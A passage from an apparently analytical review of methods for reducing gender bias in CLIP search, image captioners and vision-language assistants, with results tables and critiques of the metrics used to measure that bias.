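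Seth and colleagues built PATA in response, with 4,934 photographs of people in different settings and captions with positive and negative meanings. Collections with human captions also let researchers measure skew and accuracy on the same search. But the usual accuracy score tracks only the one image that each caption describes, while MaxSkew@1000 covers 1,000 images, and nobody checks whether the other 999 fit the query. A method could therefore score well on both measures by keeping the correct image near the top and filling the rest of the list with a balanced set of irrelevant people.

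Several methods also train on data that closely resembles the test. Berg and colleagues trained their tokens on FairFace faces and ten adjectives, and all ten adjectives reappear in the test queries. In *Balancing the Picture*, neither deleting dimensions nor adding learned tokens clearly changed CLIP's score on the edited photographs with matching backgrounds.

Results for the same method also vary between models and studies. Deleting dimensions did as well as any other method in Lian and colleagues' test. In the selective-correction study, with UTKFace as the source, it increased gender skew on all three image sets for ViT-B/32 but reduced it on all three for ViT-B/16. The two studies used different data to choose which dimensions to delete. Even before mitigation, ViT-B/16 has a MaxSkew of 0.034 on UTKFace in one paper and 0.114 in another. A developer therefore cannot compare reductions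 across papers or rely on a method's published score for a new collection.

### The FairCLIP reproduction

Independent reproductions of these methods are rare. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated a 2024 study by Luo and colleagues that used CLIP to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. The data were 10,000 eye scans with clinical notes and patient details. FairCLIP adds a penalty to CLIP's usual loss during further training:

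loss = CLIP loss + λ × Σ over groups of distance(scores for everyone, scores for the group).

The penalty is zero if the similarity scores between scans and their notes have the same distribution for women, men and everyone together. Luo and colleagues reported that the penalty made the model both fairer and more accurate.

Bakker and colleagues found that the penalty reduced the distances. Compared with ordinary further training, a version trained on race and gender together cut the distance from 27.2 to 0.2 for women and from 563 to 1.4 for men. But the diagnoses did not become fairer. The gap between women and men in how often the model predicted glaucoma rose from 3.0 points with ordinary training to 4.4 with the penalty. Overall accuracy, measured as the chance that a scan with glaucoma scores higher than one without, fell from 70.1% to 67.8%. These differences may be due to chance,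 because each model was run only three times and the results varied widely between runs, but they do not support the original claim.

The original code also differed from the published method in dividing each group's similarity scores by their sum and calculating the scores with a different formula. It used the test data to choose the best model, which makes results look better than they would on new patients. Bakker and colleagues wrote a version that follows the paper and chose models on separate data. For gender, their version matched ordinary training in accuracy (70.0%) and had a smaller difference in predictions (1.6 points), although the variation between runs was again larger than the improvement. For race, its accuracy was about ten points lower than with ordinary training.

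Diagnosing eye scans differs from searching for photographs of doctors, so the failure does not show that the retrieval methods fail too. But those methods also rely on indirect goals, such as making gender harder for a classifier to predict or reducing the gender component, and a model can meet these goals without treating men and women more equally in its actual task.

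## Mitigation trials in captioning and other generative models

A generative model returns words instead of a ranking, which gives developers more ways to intervene. They can change its training, rewrite its captions, alter the prompt or edit the numbers it computes before it answers. Researchers have tried all four but rarely judged them by the same test.

### Training a captioner to look at the person

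Early captioning models often wrote "man" because a picture showed a snowboard, regardless of the rider's gender. *Women also Snowboard* introduced the Equalizer model to stop this. Equalizer adds two terms to the usual training loss, which rewards a model for predicting each word of a human caption.

The Appearance Confusion Loss applies to a copy of the image with a flat colour covering the person. Wherever the human caption says "man" or "woman", the penalty is

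|P(woman) − P(man)|,

so the model does best by giving both words the same probability. The Confident Loss applies to the original image. For a picture of a woman it is

P(man) / (P(woman) + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For a picture of a man, the two words trade places.

If the model gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the penalty is about 0.4. If it gives "woman" 0.08, "man" 0.02 and "person" 0.90, the penalty falls to 0.25. The model can therefore keep this penalty low and still write "person" most of the time.

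The researchers applied both terms to an existing captioner, using a set of COCO pictures with about three men for every woman. The table shows the percentage of test captions that named the correct gender, the wrong gender or none.

| Training | Women: correct | Women: wrong | Women: none | Men: correct | Men: wrong | Men: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
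| Errors on "man" and "woman" count ten times | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

Equalizer cut the errors on women by more than half, partly by naming gender less often. Even among captions of women that named a gender, the share that named the wrong one fell from 42% to 18%. For men, that share rose from 5% to 7%, and the model named the correct gender much less often. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the overall error rate fell from 19.3% to 8.1%. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the original model's training data reduced it only to 18.3%.

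Equalizer also relied more on the person. The researchers blocked out one part of the image at a time to find which part most affected the word "man". That part lay on the person in 51% of cases, up from 40% with ordinary training. But when they covered the person completely, the model still wrote masculine words about twice as often as feminine ones, so it still guessed gender from the surroundings. Caption quality fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.3 on METEOR, which compares captions with human-written ones.

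The 2018 study did not measure stereotyped wording, which Equalizer increased in the later LIC tests.

### Rewriting captions

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, set out to reduce both faults. Their system, LIBRA, edits captions after another model has written them. To train it, they deliberately made human captions more biased:

1. A classifier guesses the gender from a human caption with the gendered words masked. If the guess is wrong, the wording suggests the other gender, so the program swaps the gendered words. "A woman in a tie" might become "a man in a tie".
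2. The language model T5 replaces 15% of a caption's words, leaving the gendered ones alone. The program keeps the result only if the classifier now guesses the gender correctly, with confidence more than 0.2 higher than before.
3. The program also swaps genders in some of T5's captions, again where the wording suggests the other gender.

A second network then receives the picture and a biased caption with 20% of its words hidden, and learns to restore the original human-written caption. The main version trains on captions from the last two steps. The table shows this version's effect on five of the nine captioners tested.

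| Captioner | LIC before | LIC after | Wrong gender before (%) | Wrong gender after (%) | CIDEr before | CIDEr after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 0.5 | −0.3 | 23.6 | 5.7 | 58.3 | 72.0 |
| UpDn | 4.7 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 115.1 | 110.1 |
| ClipCap | 1.1 | −1.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 103.7 | 100.6 |
| OSCAR | 2.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 119.8 | 113.1 |
| GRIT | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 123.3 | 116.8 |

After LIBRA edited the captions, LIC fell for all nine captioners. Gender errors fell for seven but rose for OSCAR and GRIT, which had made the fewest. Every captioner ended up with a gender error rate between 3.9% and 5.7%, regardless of its original rate. LIBRA seems to replace a captioner's gender predictions with its own, which reduces errors for a weak captioner but adds them for a strong one.

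In a comparison on a version of NIC, Equalizer reduced gender errors from 14.6% to 7.8% but raised LIC from 1.4 to 6.8. LIBRA reduced the errors to 5.1% and LIC to 0.4, but lowering LIC further could still increase errors. When Hirota and colleagues trained LIBRA on captions from the first two steps instead, OSCAR's LIC fell further, to −0.8, while its error rate rose to 6.8%.

OSCAR's low error rate seems to come partly from guessing. More than 90% of the people who appear with skateboards in COCO are men, so a model that writes "man" whenever it detects a skateboard will usually be right. A remedy that stops such guesses can therefore raise the error rate on COCO, even if it helps with pictures of women on skateboards.

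A control experiment supports the use of deliberately biased captions. A version trained on captions with random word changes reduced UpDn's LIC from 4.7 to 2.2, so much of LIBRA's improvement for that model could come from rewriting captions in itself rather than from training on biased ones. For OSCAR, random changes reduced LIC only from 2.4 to 2.0, while LIBRA reduced it to 0.3.

The lower CIDEr scores do not necessarily mean worse captions. In one example, LIBRA changed "standing" to "posing" in a caption about a man in front of a truck, which also fits the picture. BLEU-4 fell from 79.6 to 47.5 because the human captions used "standing", while CLIPScore rose slightly.

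All the test images had a clear gender label, so the experiment did not show what LIBRA does when a person's gender is unclear from the picture.

### Removing gender only where it is unclear

Lin and colleagues ran that test in their study of BioPro, a method that needs no retraining. BioPro is meant to remove gender from a caption when the image is ambiguous and keep it when the image is clear.

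The method starts with 5,000 images of men and 5,000 matching images of women from SocialCounterfactuals. It subtracts one image's internal representation from the other's in each pair, then finds the two directions along which these differences are largest. It removes both directions by projection, as Chuang and colleagues did with search embeddings.

BioPro corrects only images whose component along the main gender direction is below a threshold, because clear images usually have a larger component. It sets the threshold to maximise the share of ambiguous images below it plus λ times the share of clear images above it.

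The researchers used the COCO images with gender labels, including 3,410 that annotators had marked "unsure", and kept half for testing. Their composite bias rate is

CBR = √[BRₙ² + (BRₑ − BRₑ(original))²],

where BRₙ is the percentage of ambiguous images whose captions name a gender, and BRₑ is the same for clear images. For BioPro on LLaVA-1.5, these are 23.0% and 68.7%, and the original model named a gender for 80.3% of clear images. CBR is therefore √(23.0² + 11.5²) = 25.7. Lower is better.

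| Method | LLaVA-1.5: ambiguous (%) | LLaVA-1.5: clear (%) | LLaVA-1.5: CBR | LLaVA-NeXT: ambiguous (%) | LLaVA-NeXT: clear (%) | LLaVA-NeXT: CBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2 | 80.3 | 36.2 | 15.9 | 72.6 | 15.9 |
| Instruction, first wording | 21.8 | 61.8 | 28.6 | 8.3 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Instruction, second wording | 16.3 | 54.9 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 34.6 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 93.4 | 72.1 |
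| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 25.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 | 14.9 |
| BioPro on every image | 20.3 | 61.9 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 55.5 | 20.5 |

LIBRA made both models name a gender far more often, including for most of the ambiguous images. This is probably because it learned to restore human captions, whose writers often named a gender even when they could not see it.

BioPro has the best CBR for both models, but it is less selective than its purpose suggests. On LLaVA-NeXT, it removed gendered words from the captions of 3.6% of ambiguous images and 8.5% of clear ones. If the test half has the same mix as the full set, that is about 60 ambiguous images and 460 clear ones. The corresponding counts for LLaVA-1.5 are about 225 and 620.

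In the paper's results, raising the setting λ from 2 to 4 reduced gendered captions for clear images from 70.3% to 67.3%, although according to the formula a higher λ should protect more of these images. A developer would have to tune λ by trial and error.

CBR measures whether a caption names a gender, not whether the gender is correct, so a model that called every visible woman a man would score as well as one that identified them correctly. CBR also combines results for men and women, so it would not show whether a method removed "woman" more often than "man". The study reports no leakage score, so it is unclear whether BioPro affects stereotyped wording.

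### Are neutral captions always fairer?

A captioning model that always wrote "person" would make no gender errors. It would also avoid treating appearance as proof of identity, which matters most for people whose gender differs from what viewers assume. *Women also Snowboard* rejects this solution because it does not match how people describe pictures. More than half of the words for people in COCO's training captions are gendered. This usage is a weak argument against "person" on its own, since many of the gendered words were guesses.

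Lin and colleagues make the stronger claim that treating everyone identically is fair only where the difference between groups is irrelevant, a view they call difference-aware fairness. They cite research on text-only models in which common methods for reducing bias also made the models worse at recognising legitimate differences.

Whether a caption states gender matters more to blind people who rely on descriptions than to sighted readers. Blind readers cannot check the photograph for the detail that "a person holding a baby" leaves out, or easily notice that a caption has called a woman a man. Both problems argue against a blanket rule that captions should always or never state gender.

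Captions could instead describe what is visible, such as "a person with long hair and a beard", or users could choose whether captions mention gender. CBR cannot settle which approach is better, because its definition gives equal weight to a gendered guess and a lost detail. The experiments with Equalizer, LIBRA and BioPro did not measure which approach blind readers would prefer.

### Instructions and further training

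Models that answer questions need different tests. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* compared five remedies on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters:

- Prompt engineering adds an instruction not to judge people by characteristics such as gender.
- Prompt tuning inserts 20 trainable embeddings near the start of the prompt.
- Pruning deletes parts of the language model that matter for the bias score but little for general ability.
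- Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters in the language model's main layers.
- LoRA fine-tuning leaves those parameters alone and trains small additions to them.

All except prompt engineering used the loss

|P(yes) − 0.5| + |P(no) − 0.5|

on questions about traits, skills and occupations. The researchers trained on half of these and tested on the rest. The table gives the percentage of test items with a statistically significant YGap (a difference in "yes" answers between images of men and of women), followed by the change in four general benchmarks.

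| Method | Traits (%) | Skills (%) | Occupations (%) | MMBench | MME | MMMU | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 86 | 48 | 56 | | | | |
| Prompt engineering | 80 | 40 | 41 | −11% | −3% | −11% | −4% |
| Prompt tuning | 14 | 2 | 15 | −59% | −57% | −2% | −22% |
| Pruning 10% | 54 | 40 | 33 | −35% | −17% | −32% | −19% |
| Full fine-tuning | 38 | 18 | 29 | −24% | −17% | +23% | −14% |
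| LoRA fine-tuning | 56 | 22 | 38 | −10% | −14% | +2% | −5% |

Prompt tuning nearly eliminated the measured bias but ruined the models for other uses. The researchers recommend fine-tuning, with LoRA as the more cautious choice. LoRA reduced bias far more than the written instruction did, and it lowered general ability by about the same amount on two of the benchmarks.

The averages don't show how widely the models differed. Fine-tuning halved the share of biased traits in InternVL2-8B and almost eliminated its gaps for skills and occupations. Both kinds of fine-tuning increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had been the least biased of the five models.

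The training target is also questionable. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.35 for men and 0.25 for women when asked whether a stranger is arrogant. Perfect training would raise both to 0.50. The gap would disappear, but the model would become more likely to call a stranger of either gender arrogant. The better answer is "unsure", which the loss does not reward. The researchers chose this target because the models rarely gave "unsure" a high probability before training.

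The training target may also explain some of the lost ability, because it teaches models to be undecided between "yes" and "no", and MME consists of yes-or-no questions. The study did not test captions or other free text, so it does not show whether a fine-tuned model describes men and women more fairly.

### Synthetic pictures in the prompt

The VL-BICLE tests showed that examples in a prompt can shift a captioner's gender errors. Xiang and colleagues tried to weaken this effect by replacing the example photographs with artificial ones. They used FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to generate images from the original captions, then put these images in the prompt with the same captions. Every prompt contained examples of only men or only women.

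The models named a gender less often with artificial examples, which could reduce errors without reducing bias. The researchers therefore calculated the error-rate gap using only captions that named a gender. The gap shrank in 24 of 32 comparisons across four models, grew in six and stayed the same in two. The largest improvement was for Phi-3.5-Vision, whose gap fell from 2.53 to 1.63 percentage points after eight examples of women using FLUX images.

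Most changes were much smaller, and only five of the 24 reductions reached 0.3 points, or about three captions in this test. Restricting the comparison to captions that name a gender does not fully solve the problem either, because artificial examples may make a model avoid gender in difficult pictures, leaving easier ones to compare. Comparing only images for which the model named a gender under both conditions would be fairer.

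CLIPScore typically changed by less than 0.5, so caption quality changed little on that measure. The researchers did not try artificial images in the pronoun task, where the gender of the examples had by far the largest effect. They also did not compare artificial images with a balanced set of real examples, which had already kept Phi's gap small and requires no image generator.

### Editing internal activations

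Another group of methods changes a model's activations. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Ideally, each position in the list, which they call a neuron, stands for one recognisable feature.

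Their method, DebiasLens, looks for neurons that are active for at least 90% of the images of one group but not for other groups. It sets the strongest one for each group to zero, reconstructs the embedding and mixes the result with the original:

new v = α × reconstruction + (1 − α) × v,

usually with α = 0.6.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the share of questions with a significant gender gap from 62% to 50%, and the MME score rose slightly, from 1,440 to 1,454. Using only the reconstruction (α = 1) reduced the share to 41% but lowered MME to 1,152. In InternVL2-8B, the share fell by 40 to 50%, with a modest loss of general ability.

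In a control experiment on CLIP's image encoder, switching off the gender neurons gave a MaxSkew of 0.139, and switching off random neurons gave 0.141. The unaltered encoder scored 0.188 or 0.219, depending on the table. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from passing the embedding through the autoencoder, not from targeting gender neurons. The same could be true of the improvements in LLaVA and InternVL2. An and colleagues tested image search and question answering, but not captioning.

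Lan and colleagues instead edit the language model's layers, which Zhao and colleagues had found most sensitive to replaced activations. Their method, RES-FAIR, uses multiple-choice questions about which gender is better at a job. It sends activations from a layer straight to the model's output and checks whether the answer is "fair", such as "equal" or "both". It then separately averages the activations behind fair answers and those behind biased ones. For each new input, it removes the biased direction and strengthens the fair one.

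| Model | Fair answers before (%) | Fair answers after (%) | General question answering before (%) | General question answering after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 55 | 68 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 77 | 84 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70 | 82 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 75 | 86 | 80.1 | 80.0 |

On questions about gender with images from PAIRS, RES-FAIR produced more fair answers than LoRA fine-tuning for all four models, with almost no loss in general question answering.

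The researchers cannot have run exactly the formula they published. Its last step projects each activation onto a single fair direction, so every result would be a multiple of the same vector. That would erase nearly all information about the picture and the question, and general accuracy would collapse. Reproducing the method would require the code.

The test is also easy to satisfy because "equal" is always a fair answer, so a model could learn to favour that word without changing how it treats the person in a photograph. In one trial with a weaker setting, Qwen2.5-VL-32B replied only "Fair fair." Better answers to these questions do not show that a model's captions contain fewer gender errors or stereotypes.

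*ViD* (2026) includes a captioning test. The method makes a model rely more on the image and less on patterns learned from text, without further training. It reduced measured gender bias by 14.7% on FACET and moved a gender score for LLaVA's COCO captions from 0.6708 to 0.9978. If that score is a ratio between the genders, as a target near 1 would suggest, mistakes about men and women could offset each other and still give a score near 1.
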